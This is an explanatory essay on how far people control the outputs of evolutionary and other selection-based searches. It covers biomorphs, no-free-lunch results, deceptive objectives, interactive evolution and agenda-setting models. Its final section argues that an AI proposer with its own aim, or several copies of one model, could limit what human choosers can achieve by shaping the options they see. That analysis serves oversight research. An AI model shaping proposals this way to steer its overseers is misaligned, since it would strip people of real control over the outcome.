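# Human selection and control over what evolutionary and other search processes produce

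## How selection-based search works, and why choosing looks like control

Selection-based search is a way to get something without first working out how to make it. A process produces variants, a person or another process selects some of them, and the next round starts from those. Animal breeding works this way, and so does natural selection, which has no breeder. Programmers have run versions of it on computers since the 1950s. The training of today's AI models is related, but more distantly than popular accounts suggest.

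People who use selection-based search often say they stay in control because they set the objective and accept or reject the results. This claim is plausible but vague. Stating it precisely requires some knowledge of how the search runs and a definition of control that does not assume the claim is true.

### The search loop

A *candidate* is a design, program, model or organism that a search produces to be judged. The *generator* is whatever produces the candidates, such as mutation, a training procedure, a language model or an earlier candidate. The *judge* is the person, test or model whose verdict determines which candidates stay, and *selection* means keeping or copying some candidates rather than others because of that verdict. Sometimes the judge scores each candidate by a written rule, called an *objective function*, and the search is for candidates with higher scores.

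The simplest computer version of selection-based search is the evolutionary algorithm. *Evolutionary Algorithm*, an entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness in an online reference on AI safety, lists its steps. The program starts with a population of solutions, usually random ones. It picks pairs of parents, combines each pair to produce offspring, makes small random changes to the offspring, and replaces less fit members of the population with them. Then it repeats these steps.

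Selection-based search is effective mainly because selection is repeated, so each round can build on earlier successes. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, retell a comparison by the zoologist Richard Dawkins. A monkey typing at random on M keys has one chance in Mⁿ of producing a given phrase of n characters. If a rule keeps each letter as soon as it is right, the phrase needs only about n × M keystrokes. For a phrase of 28 characters and a keyboard of 27 keys, random typing takes about 10⁴⁰ attempts, while typing with the rule takes about 756 keystrokes. As Bullock (2006) remarks in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, the example assumes a target phrase, and natural selection has no target.

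### One run of the biomorphs

In the mid-1980s Dawkins wrote a second program in which a person's eye took the place of the target. It draws branching stick figures, which he called biomorphs. Each has nine genes, and each gene is a whole number. In the drawing rule that Martin and colleagues set out, eight of the genes fix the direction and length of the strokes and the ninth fixes how many times the figure branches. A mutation adds 1 to a single gene or subtracts 1 from it. Dawkins, in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, recalls the screen: a parent in the middle, its offspring around it, and a mouse with which the user picked the one to breed from. (An editor's note to his recollection puts the litter at fourteen; other accounts give eight or nine.)

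Suppose the parent is a Y, an upright stem with two arms, and its genes are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2. Each of the nine genes can go up or down, so there are eighteen possible children. Raising gene 1 spreads the arms. Raising gene 4 lengthens the stem, and lowering gene 5 lays the arms flat, so that the Y becomes a T. Raising gene 9 makes the figure branch once more, which puts a small upright twig on the end of each arm. Genes 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 affect only figures that branch more often than this one, so the ten children that differ in those genes look exactly like their parent.

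The user wants a tree, so they click on the child with the twigs. In the next litter, a mutation that raises gene 2 by one gives a child a second twig on each arm, pointing outwards. The same mutation a generation earlier would have changed nothing visible. The user clicks again. Each choice keeps one figure and makes it the starting point for the next litter.

Dawkins expected to breed trees, but after a day of clicking he had shapes like insects. The journalist Kevin Kelly, who tells the story in *Out of Control*, counts 28 ancestral forms between the first dot and the insect that Dawkins most wanted to keep. As Bullock describes the process, the computer alters the current figure at random and the user only sifts the results. He compares this to the selective breeding of plants and livestock. Researchers have since built many systems of this kind, called interactive evolution, in which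 a person's choices replace a written objective function.

### Searches with one round, and searches with one candidate

Best-of-n sampling in language models is a very short version of the loop. As *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, a model draws N independent responses to a prompt, a reward model (a function that assigns higher numbers to preferable responses) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes this as a Monte Carlo search (a search by random sampling) that needs no further training. The same model then handles the next prompt, unaffected by which responses were kept or rejected.

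A single round of selection also has diminishing returns. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of four responses would average 0.8, the best of nine 0.9, and the best of ninety-nine 0.99. The last ninety responses add less to the best score than the first four. An evolutionary algorithm partly avoids this because each new round samples around the winners of the previous one.

Gradient training looks very different from selection because it adjusts one model rather than choosing among rivals. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. For each of them, the training procedure computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the error on the training data. It then shifts all of them a little in the direction that reduces the error.

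The mathematics overlaps all the same. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that evolutionary biologists use to account for change in an average:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is some trait, θ̄ is its mean over the candidates, and w is the number of copies a candidate leaves relative to the average. The first term, the covariance, is what selection contributes, and the second is change in the candidates themselves. If a search starts with four candidates of heights 1, 2, 3 and 4, discards the shorter two and copies each of the others twice, the mean height rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and the covariance term equals that gain of 1. If copying also makes every candidate 0.2 shorter, the second term is −0.2 and the net gain is 0.8.

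Frank then rewrites the first term as a slope (how steeply success rises with the trait) multiplied by a variance (how much the candidates differ in the trait), which in the example is 0.8 × 1.25. When the candidates are so close together that they are practically one, the slope becomes a gradient, some other measure of the terrain's curvature replaces the variance, and the formula describes the updating of a single model. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) proves the more specific result that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random batches of data, faithfully simulates asexual evolution once a particular kind of random noise is added. Adam, a widely used refinement, first needs a change to its momentum term.

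Frank, however, presents his law as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis, and a shared equation cannot show that what breeders know about dogs holds for neural networks. Engineers also do not ordinarily add Grimmer's noise. Natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly, too, in how much information they can absorb. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that natural selection among human ancestors absorbed a handful of bits per generation, and treats gradient descent's far greater capacity as the most important known difference between the two.

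People's control over the result depends mostly on when they make choices. The user of the biomorph program chooses at every generation. In gradient training, people choose the objective and the data beforehand and accept or reject the model afterwards, but a calculation determines how the model changes in between.

### Found and not designed

Elmore's popular account, *AI is found, not designed*, argues that engineers build the process that finds a model rather than writing the model's abilities into it. The possible parameter settings form a space, most of it useless. Gradient descent moves through this space towards settings that fit the human data better, until every small move would make the fit worse. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same contrast in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, calling AI systems grown rather than crafted.

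A bridge designer can state what a girder is for before anyone has made it, whereas an engineer who has trained a network knows how well it scored but must investigate afterwards what its parameters do. Biomorphs show the same gap in knowledge on a small scale. If the first eight genes can each take seven values and the ninth can take eight, there are 7⁸ × 8 = 46,118,408 possible sets of genes, and the drawing rule determines what each one looks like before the search begins. Dawkins wrote that rule, but he still had to search to learn that some of the drawings would look like insects.

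"Found" somewhat overstates the case. Elmore writes of a search through all possible configurations, but gradient descent follows one path and leaves almost the whole space unvisited. She also treats natural selection and gradient descent as basically the same process, although the equivalence she cites holds only under stated conditions. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training with a breeder's work instead. People also design the network's architecture, the data and the objective, and some would like to design more. Goodfire, a company that makes tools for inspecting the insides of networks, proposes in *intentional design* to use such tools to shape what a model learns from each item of data. The company has a stake in the idea, which is mainly a research programme for now.

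### Selection, control and the awkward case of evolution

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimisation" covers two different things, selection and control. A selection process, such as an ordinary search algorithm, can try any element of a space of possibilities, get feedback on it, and try another, with only the final output counting. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, uses sensors and actuators to follow a single path, so each decision matters and early ones change which later ones are available. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, illustrates selection with a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back, over and over, until the owner found the target.

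Selection and control also differ in how we measure success. We can inspect a search algorithm's alternatives and compare its output with a random element of the search space. A missile's target is small only relative to the other places the missile might have gone, and someone has to specify those places. Selection and control can also be nested inside each other. A chess program has to play each game well move by move, which is control, and it does so by searching through possible moves. Engineers also often use a search to produce a controller, as when they train a robot's network in simulation.

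Natural evolution does not fit neatly into the division between selection and control. It produces many variants in parallel and keeps some, which resembles selection. But each generation starts from what the previous one left, most of the space is out of reach at any moment, earlier steps cannot be undone, and there is no final output that the earlier steps served to produce. Demski regards evolution as obviously a selection process, yet admits that it resembles an online algorithm, in which every step counts as it happens, a feature he had proposed as the mark of control. He ends by suggesting that the distinction may work better for classifying kinds of analysis than kinds of object.

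That suggestion fits the biomorphs. The user selects from a handful of explicit options in each litter, but over thirty litters the user is steering, because each click chooses the parent of the next litter and the first version of the program kept no record of genes to return to. This is a large part of why choosing looks like control.

### What control means, and its grades

Demski's distinction concerns how a process works, while the claim about human control concerns how much people's wishes affect the outcome. From here on, "control" means the degree to which the outcome would have differed, in the direction people wanted, if they had wanted something else. For example, two people might use the biomorph program, one wanting wide figures and the other narrow ones. If the first ends up with wide figures and the second with narrow ones, they controlled width. If both end up with the same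 figure, neither controlled width, however many times they clicked and however much in charge they felt.

People have the most control when they specify the result. They state what they want in enough detail that the process produces it, and a different statement would have produced a different thing. Steering among offers gives them less control. They choose from what the generator puts forward and their choices influence the next offers, so a change in their wishes changes the course of the search, within the range of what turns up. A *veto* is weaker still, because it lets people reject what is offered but not determine what is offered next. Someone who may only delete biomorphs that another person has bred holds a veto. If they had wanted something else, different biomorphs would have survived, but the breeding would have gone on as before.

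Even in a toy program, it can be much harder to reach a particular form by selection than by setting its genes directly. Dawkins came across a biomorph shaped like a chalice and offered $1,000 to the first person who could produce its genes. Thomas Reed, a software engineer in California, did so within a year. Kelly reports that Reed estimated his search at forty hours, and that he spent 38 of them setting genes directly, in a mode Dawkins called genetic engineering. Reed said, "There is no way I could have found it by breeding."

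### The argument for human control

A careful advocate of human control would argue that people steer a search, and that steering is enough for control even though people, like breeders, cannot specify what the search produces. The strongest form of this argument uses the biomorph program as its most favourable example.

1. **People can give a search any objective, including human judgement.** The program runs on nothing but its user's taste, so even a quality that nobody can put into a formula will serve.
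2. **Whoever chooses among the candidates sets the direction, whoever proposes them.** Mutation adds or subtracts 1 without regard to what the user likes. On this view the trend over many generations comes from the clicks.
3. **People can tell good candidates from bad.** Recognising a thing is often easier than making it. A user who could not draw a convincing insect can still spot one in a litter.
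4. **What passes judgement has the quality judged and does not merely appear to have it.** With a drawing the two coincide, because the look of the figure is all that the user is after. Elsewhere the judge has to get behind appearances.
5. **That quality persists in descendants and in new situations, and it brings nothing harmful with it.** A biomorph's genes pass to its offspring with one small change at a time, and the same genes always draw the same figure.
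6. **Only people decide what the process copies.** No biomorph leaves offspring until a user clicks on it.
7. **Candidates do nothing that matters before people judge them, and rejecting them stays affordable.** An unwanted figure sits on the screen until the next click removes it, and the user loses nothing by its going.

Therefore people control the outcome.

The first two premises give people a way to direct the search. The third and fourth make their judgements worth following, the fifth makes the result last beyond the moment of judging, and the last two ensure that the process waits for people's verdict and that they can say no. Since control is a matter of degree, the conclusion can still hold if a premise is only partly true. People may then steer the search less precisely than they suppose, or only be able to veto what it produces.

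## Whether a search can be given any objective

The first premise of the argument for human control is that people can give a search any objective, including their own judgement. This premise combines three separate claims: that a search will run with any scoring rule, that it will find high scorers under any rule, and that people can write a rule for what they want.

A search can run with any scoring rule. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a number for each candidate, which could be the count of vowels in a program's source code. But no search finds high-scoring candidates under every rule, and people can specify what they want mostly in cases where a machine can check for it. Interactive evolution reduces how much they have to specify by letting them judge candidates directly. It has worked very well in some experiments, usually with a lot of computer assistance.

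### All objectives, on average

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search algorithm beats any other once we average over every possible objective function. Their setting is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores. The algorithm looks at one candidate, learns its score, and uses the scores so far to decide where to look next, never looking at the same candidate twice. It knows nothing else about the problem. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem is that for any two algorithms a and b, any number of looks m, any measure of performance c and any value k,

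Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over all objective functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of scores that algorithm a has seen after m looks, and c turns that sequence into a single figure, such as the best score so far. The symbol δ equals 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the objective functions on which an algorithm performs at exactly level k, and the two counts always match.

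Suppose there are four candidates, A, B, C and D, and each scores either 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible objective functions. One algorithm checks A and then B. Another checks D first, then C if D scored 1 or A if D scored 0. Whichever candidate an algorithm checks first scores 1 under 8 of the 16 functions. The second candidate scores 1 under 4 of the remaining 8. Both algorithms therefore find a 1 within two checks under 12 functions. No algorithm can do better, because each unchecked candidate scores 1 under exactly half of the functions that fit the scores so far. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that moves towards high scores finds them no more often, on average across all the functions, than one that moves towards low scores.

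The standard reply is that nobody draws real problems at random from the set of all functions. Most of those functions have no pattern, but in real problems similar candidates tend to have similar scores. Two biomorphs that differ by 1 in a single gene usually look much alike, so a user who likes one will probably like the other.

Igel and Toussaint make this reply precise. They review a sharper version of the theorem, under which all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if reshuffling the scores among the candidates always yields a function in the set. The four functions under which exactly one candidate scores 1 form such a set, and every order of search takes 2.5 looks on average to find the winner. Now add the function under which A and B both score 1, but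 not the functions for the other pairs. Searching in the order A, B, C, D now takes 2.2 looks on average to find a winner, and the reverse order takes 2.6.

All algorithms tie only on sets of functions that are closed under permutation, and such sets are rare. With four candidates, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions are closed. Igel and Toussaint also show that a set is never closed if there is a limit on how sharply the score can change between neighbouring candidates, as there is in most practical problems. They claim only that this makes it possible for some algorithm to do better than others, which they call a "free appetizer".

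Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the non-uniformity of real problems does not by itself tell anyone which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that it fits the problems people run it on. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), and presumably their algorithms now fit the instances they care about. A general preference for simplicity is not enough to make an all-purpose search work well either. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) finds that some algorithms outperform others under a prior of that kind, but by a somewhat limited margin.

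An objective is only part of what people have to supply to a search. The generator, which produces the candidates, relies on assumptions about where good ones lie. If someone changes the objective but not the generator, those assumptions may be wrong for the new problem, and the search may then do worse than random sampling.

### Objectives that point the wrong way

Even on a problem with plenty of structure, a sensible objective can be deceptive, meaning that it leads the search into a dead end. The standard demonstration uses a pair of mazes that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed. The search evolves a small neural network that steers a simulated robot using six rangefinders, which detect walls, and four sensors that give the rough direction of the exit. Scoring each robot by how close to the exit it finishes is an obvious rule, but it is deceptive here because the mazes contain culs-de-sac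 that come near the exit. Robots that drive into one score well and leave many offspring, while a robot on the right route has to move away from the exit first, so it scores badly and drops out.

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, reran these experiments. On the harder maze, only 4 of 30 runs with the distance rule produced a robot that reached the exit, although each run could test up to 250,000 robots. They also ran Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, which ignores the exit and scores a robot by how unusual its behaviour is:

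ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is where the robot finishes, μᵢ is the i-th nearest finishing place of another robot, and k was 15. A robot gets a low score if it ends in a cul-de-sac where many others have finished, and a high one if it is the first round a new corner. Novelty search solved the harder maze after 33,320 tests on average.

A better objective would also have worked. When Woolley and Stanley rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the true route, the search needed 26,954 tests on average. Deception is therefore a fault in a particular objective, and someone who knows the route can fix it. But people usually turn to a search because they do not know the route. Novelty search does not require that knowledge, but it cannot be aimed at a chosen goal. Somebody who wanted the robot to reach a different corner would run the same search and pick a different robot at the end.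 Novelty search also tends to miss the goal when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each visitor saw 15 images, picked the appealing ones as parents, and could publish the result for others to continue. One chain of users reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations, and another reached a butterfly in 90. Woolley and Stanley later made such images the explicit target and ran the same evolutionary algorithm without people. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) reports that none of 20 attempts, each lasting 30,000 generations, reproduced the skull. Their explanation is that the ancestors of an image often do not resemble it, so a rule that rewards resemblance discards them.

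They acknowledge that the interpretation is controversial. The comparison is also less favourable to human choice than it looks. Picbreeder's users only had to arrive at something worth keeping, which is easier than producing a particular skull, and the site's best-known images are the ones that turned out well. In a fair comparison, people would have had to breed a skull that somebody else had specified. Many of them would probably have failed, just as Thomas Reed thought he could never have found Dawkins's chalice by breeding.

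Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability (2009) formally describes which targets selection can reach. It models an organism as a function from circumstances to responses, and assumes an ideal function that gives the best response in every circumstance. Selection acts only on how well each mutant agrees with the ideal over a limited sample of circumstances. A class of functions is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any ideal in the class using numbers of generations, organisms and samples that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Valiant proved that simple conjunctions ("respond if A and C both hold") are evolvable when all circumstances are equally likely.

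Selection cannot always reach an objective, even one that can be stated exactly in a single line. Parity functions are an example. A parity function gives a response when an odd number of conditions on some list hold. Any two different parity functions agree in exactly half of all circumstances, even if their lists differ by a single condition. Every wrong list therefore gets the same score, so selection cannot guide the search toward the right one, which a mutation has to hit by chance. A program that can examine the examples one by one can find the right list with simple algebra, but a search that receives only a total score cannot find it in a reasonable time.

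### Writing down what is wanted

Even if selection can reach whatever the rule rewards, people still have to write a rule that rewards what they want. A well-known failure comes from Paul Layzell's experiments, which Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. He allowed ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer wired up each candidate on a real board through programmable switches and measured its output.

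In early trials Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. This gave the search almost nothing to select, because a random arrangement of transistors hardly ever oscillates. He therefore added a reward for strong output of any kind, even noise. Signals above 60 cycles a second received a further reward, which was larger when the frequency was steadier and closer to the target.

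With this rule, 10 of 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. Popular retellings describe an experiment that produced a radio instead of an oscillator, and leave out the half of the runs that worked.

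Swapping the transistors in the real oscillators for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell presumably wanted a circuit that would survive both, but the rule didn't require it.

In the radio experiment, Layzell's original rule described his aim fairly well, but the search could make no progress with it. As Woolley and Stanley did with their waypoints, he then rewarded an intermediate step, in his case a loud signal, and some circuits earned the reward without going any further. Waypoints in a maze are safe to reward because a robot can hardly pass them all without approaching the exit, but a loud signal is a much weaker sign that a circuit is about to oscillate. Anyone who adds intermediate rewards to make an objective reachable runs this risk, which is one way a search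 can produce high scores without the quality they are meant to measure.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs for problems where this risk is smaller. A language model proposes changes to a program, a user-written evaluation function runs and scores each new version, and high-scoring versions go back into the model's prompts for further changes. DeepMind's researchers named the need for an automated evaluator as its main limitation. The user also supplies the scoring program in later systems of the same kind, such as OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve.

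These systems are confined to tasks that a machine can check for two reasons. A run may need thousands of evaluations, far more than a person could give. And a language model proposes many changes that look plausible but are wrong, so the loop needs a check that does not depend on plausibility. Multiplying matrices in fewer steps is an ideal task because a machine can confirm that the answer is correct and count the steps, and people want little else from the result. Being checkable is not enough by itself, since a machine checked Layzell's circuits too. The systems do best when the score also measures nearly everything people want from the result.

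Users can widen the range of possible objectives by having a language model grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as a program's simplicity, and DeepMind's design allows this. The search then selects for whatever the model scores highly. Most of what people care about in an essay, a policy or an assistant's manner with a distressed user would have to be graded this way.

### A person in place of the rule

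A person can choose among a search's results without a formula for what they want. They can also change their mind when something unexpected turns up, as Dawkins did when his tree shapes began to look like insects. This is an attraction of the method, but it makes it harder to say that the person gives the search an objective, because what they want comes partly from what the search has produced.

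The best evidence for human choice comes from the same mazes. Woolley and Stanley recruited six people who knew evolutionary algorithms and asked each to evolve five solutions to each maze. The screen showed the trails of twelve robots at a time. Users picked promising robots, then requested an ordinary generation of offspring, a short novelty search starting from those robots, or an automatic optimisation to complete the solution. All 30 runs on the harder maze succeeded, after an average of 7,481 tests, less than a quarter of the number novelty search needed alone. On average, users made 32 choices and took under seven minutes. Their robots also had much simpler networks.

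The waypoint rule had the route through the maze built into it and still needed more than three times as many tests as the users did, so being able to see the route probably doesn't fully explain the users' advantage. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people notice things the waypoints leave out. A robot that loops back on itself before rejoining the route may be as unpromising as one stuck in a corner, and writing a rule to cover every such case would be laborious. This is an advantage of human judgement, and the size of the effect suggests it could matter outside mazes too.

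Five other people worked on the mazes with the same view and the same optimiser, but without the novelty search. On the easier maze they needed an average of 12,741 tests, against 22,116 for novelty search with no person involved, so their choices still helped a good deal. On the harder maze they needed 24,447 tests, close to the figure for the waypoint rule, and an average of about 1,180 operations, with a very wide spread between runs. Much of the advantage on the harder maze therefore depended on the options people had to choose from.

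For a larger study, *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024) released Genetic Car Designer to the public. In this program, an evolutionary algorithm designs a two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. Users could watch, choose cars for breeding, alter a design with sliders, or borrow from several displays of earlier designs. One display showed a random selection. The others used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides designs by some feature, such as average wheel size, and keeps the best one found in each division. The researchers analysed 808 sessions, some of which may have come from the same people, and measured how much the best car improved on the best of the first generation.

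| What the user did | Share of sessions | Mean improvement | Mean session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched only | 50% | 124% | 7 minutes |
| Used only the editor | 36% | 243% | 12 minutes |
| Used the editor and the displays | 14% | 420% | 28 minutes |

People who took part got significantly better cars, in the statistical sense, than people who watched. The difference between the two active groups was not statistically significant, even though their averages were far apart. Users also sorted themselves into the groups, and a longer session gives the algorithm more generations, so the table does not show how much of the improvement was due to the people.

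It is even weaker evidence about selection, because users in the most active group spent about 60% of their time in the editor, where moving a slider specifies part of the car directly. The distance score also guided the algorithm throughout, so these users were adding to a written rule that already captured the aim. Walton and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the MAP-Elites displays improved the design process more than random ones, although people picked more designs from the MAP-Elites displays.

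Direct design by people also has mixed effects. Huang, Howard and colleagues (*EvoRobogami*, 2022) had 13 students design legged robots for three kinds of terrain, then put the designs into the starting population of an evolutionary run. A mixture of human and random designs worked best. The human designs helped most on terrain where a good robot was easy to imagine, and poor human designs could make the final result worse.

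Human judges also get tired. Hideyuki Takagi, whom Woolley and Stanley cite on this point, estimated that a typical session of interactive evolution lasts 10 to 20 generations. At that rate, the Picbreeder skull would have taken one person at least four sittings. Picbreeder got past this limit by passing images from user to user, so no single person's wishes governed the whole line of descent. In the mazes, novelty search did most of the searching between human choices.

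Another way to reduce the burden on the judge is to ask easier questions. In *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, Powers, Pell and Bongard asked the judge only which of two candidates is better, instead of asking for scores. A program then sorts the candidates into a tree and calculates scores from their positions. They tested this with 13 search methods on 24 test functions, using simulated judges. When every answer was correct, the searches did at least as well as with the true scores, except for one method that struggled on half of the functions. When 5% of the answers were wrong, 34% of the combinations of method and function did significantly worse.

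Such sensitivity is understandable, because placing a new candidate in a tree of a few thousand may take twelve comparisons, and at 95% accuracy the chance of getting all twelve right is only about 54%. Real people would probably make fewer mistakes when one candidate is plainly better, which the simulation did not allow for. But the workload would still be too much for them. The experiments ran to 5,000 candidates, and sorting that many takes more than 50,000 comparisons, or about 75 hours of judging for a single run at five seconds per comparison.

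The remaining option is to ask people occasionally and let the search continue from their answer. Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, tested whether the search then keeps to what the user chose. They used a maze whose inner ring has three exits, and a fixed rule stood in for a user who prefers one of them. Without any selection, about 33% of the solutions took the preferred exit. The researchers then restarted the search from the chosen solutions without changing the objective. When each candidate was a list of points forming a path, 65% of the solutions took the preferred exit and 18% took a wrong one. When each candidate was a neural network controlling a robot, only 44% took the preferred exit and 52% took a wrong one. A small change to a network can send the robot somewhere else entirely, so the offspring of a chosen network often did not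 take the preferred exit.

Hagg and colleagues modeled the user's choice so that the search would keep to it. They compressed the candidates' many parameters into two dimensions, then measured each new candidate's distance to the nearest solution the user had chosen and to the nearest one the user had rejected. Dividing the first distance by the sum of both gives a drift value. A candidate at distance 1 from a chosen solution and 3 from a rejected one has a drift of 0.25. They then added a penalty for drift to the search's objective function, which put the user's preference back into a written score. Together with the restart, the penalty raised the share of paths through the preferred exit to 72% and the share of robots to 60%, but 36% of the robots still left by the wrong exit.

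## Choosing among candidates that something else proposes

The second premise of the argument for human control is that whoever chooses among the candidates sets the direction, no matter who proposes them. This is mostly true when the generator is blind, as mutation is in the biomorph program, and its candidates differ in ways the chooser cares about. It is less true when the generator has a direction of its own. A proposer with an aim can leave the chooser no better off than with no proposal, and AI systems that design their own successors determine which options people see.

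### How much a choice can contribute

Someone who picks one of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of sixteen supplies at most four bits, because four well-chosen questions are enough to identify any of the sixteen. Ten such picks supply at most 40 bits, so they can lead to at most 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) different results.

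Forty bits is only enough to store five letters of plain text, and a program can be vastly longer. Harris (2026) calculates in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that the number of different programs that could fit in a terabyte of memory has more than 2.4 trillion digits. Singling out one of them takes about 8 trillion bits. Nearly all of them would crash or run forever without doing anything useful. The generator has to narrow that space to sixteen programs worth looking at. It also determines everything the sixteen have in common, because choosing among them can't change that.

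Choosers reach the limit only if they are equally likely to pick any of the candidates. An overseer who approves 95% of proposals supplies about 0.29 bits per decision on average. An automatic judge can make far more choices than a person, but people then contribute only the rule it applies, no matter how many times it applies that rule.

A few bits can still give people a lot of control if they use them all on one trait. Suppose a user is breeding for width, and each litter of sixteen varies around its parent in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The widest of the sixteen will be about 1.8 cm wider than the parent on average, so ten rounds of choosing, which take 40 bits in total, will add nearly 18 cm. Always picking the narrowest would remove as much. The same 40 bits give less control over each trait when the user selects for several. Someone who cares equally about ten unrelated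 traits, and picks the best total each time, gains only about 5.6 standard deviations on each. Choosing also can't change the width if the generator never varies it.

A real search can also fall far short of the limit. Singling out one of the 46 million sets of biomorph genes takes about 25.5 bits, and a choice from a litter of fourteen supplies up to 3.8, so seven choices could in principle reach any biomorph, including Dawkins's chalice. But Thomas Reed thought he could never have bred the chalice. Each litter contains only close relatives of its parent, many of which look identical, so most choices provide very little information about a distant target.

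### Proposers with an aim

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied what happens when the proposer, unlike blind mutation, cares which candidate wins. In their model, an agenda setter puts a single proposal to voters, who must either accept it or get a fallback that the law specifies. The setter is typically an official, such as a school superintendent, who knows what the voters want and would like the largest budget they will pass.

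The logic is easiest to follow with one voter. Suppose the chooser's ideal budget is 50, the fallback is 20 and the proposer wants 100. Suppose also that the chooser minds a budget that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low by the same amount. A budget of 80 is then as bad as the fallback, and anything between 20 and 80 is better. The proposer therefore offers 80, and the chooser accepts. (The model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes. If not, 79 would do.)

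The worse the fallback is for the chooser, the more the proposer can get. If the fallback were 40, the chooser would refuse anything above 60. If it were 10, the proposer could get 90, and if it were zero, the full 100. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off when officials can raise some tax revenue without asking them, because voters with a decent fallback lose less by rejecting the next proposal.

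A change in Oregon law provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often fell back to little or no spending. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's budget in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited the setters' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

The model also shows a weakness in measuring control only by whether the outcome responds to people's wishes. With the fallback at 20, a chooser whose ideal is 40 ends up with 60, and one whose ideal is 50 ends up with 80. A higher ideal leads to a higher outcome, so the choosers have some control in that sense, but even with a veto, both end up exactly as far from their ideal as the fallback would have left them.

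None of this applies to a generator that has no aim. If a single proposal falls at random between 0 and 100, the chooser will accept it 60% of the time, and accepted proposals will miss the ideal by 15 on average, half as much as the setter's offer of 80 does. The chooser has the same powers as before, so the whole difference comes from the proposer. With sixteen random proposals to choose from, the nearest will miss the ideal by about 3 on average.

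A language model that proposes changes to a program falls between a blind source of proposals and the setter in the agenda-setting model. It is not blind, because training has made some proposals much likelier than others. But the agenda-setting model also requires the setter to know what the chooser will accept and to be the only source of proposals. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, himself warns that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

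Rival proposals are one way to return power to the chooser. If a second proposer wants a budget of zero, it can beat an offer of 80 with an offer of 21. The first must then offer less than 79, and so on until both are close to 50. This works only if the rivals want different things or each wants its own proposal to win. If two proposers both want 100 and care only about the result, neither has a reason to offer less than 80. Asking several copies of one AI model for proposals may therefore do little to protect against an aim they share. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would remove all or only some of the setter's power.

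Repeated offers can also help the chooser. A chooser who can make a counter-offer, or who loses little by refusing 80 and waiting, should be able to get something nearer 50 if the proposer minds the delay more. But when there are many choosers, repetition can also help the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, tailoring each to whatever the last vote left in place. In a wide range of settings, including the division of money, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to future proposals.

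An example with short-sighted voters illustrates how this is possible. Three voters hold 4 coins each and the setter has none. She first proposes 5, 5 and 0 for the voters and 2 for herself, which the first two voters support. She then proposes 6, 0 and 1, keeping 5, and the first and third support that. Finally she proposes 0, 1 and 2, keeping 9, with the support of the second and third. Each proposal made a majority better off, but all three voters end up with less than they had at the start. A lone chooser can't lose in this way, because they can refuse any offer that is worse than what they have. Human choice is therefore a weaker safeguard when the choosers are a group with conflicting interests. Some other voting rules do protect a group, since voters who may have to reconsider a decision later have a reason to defend one another's shares.

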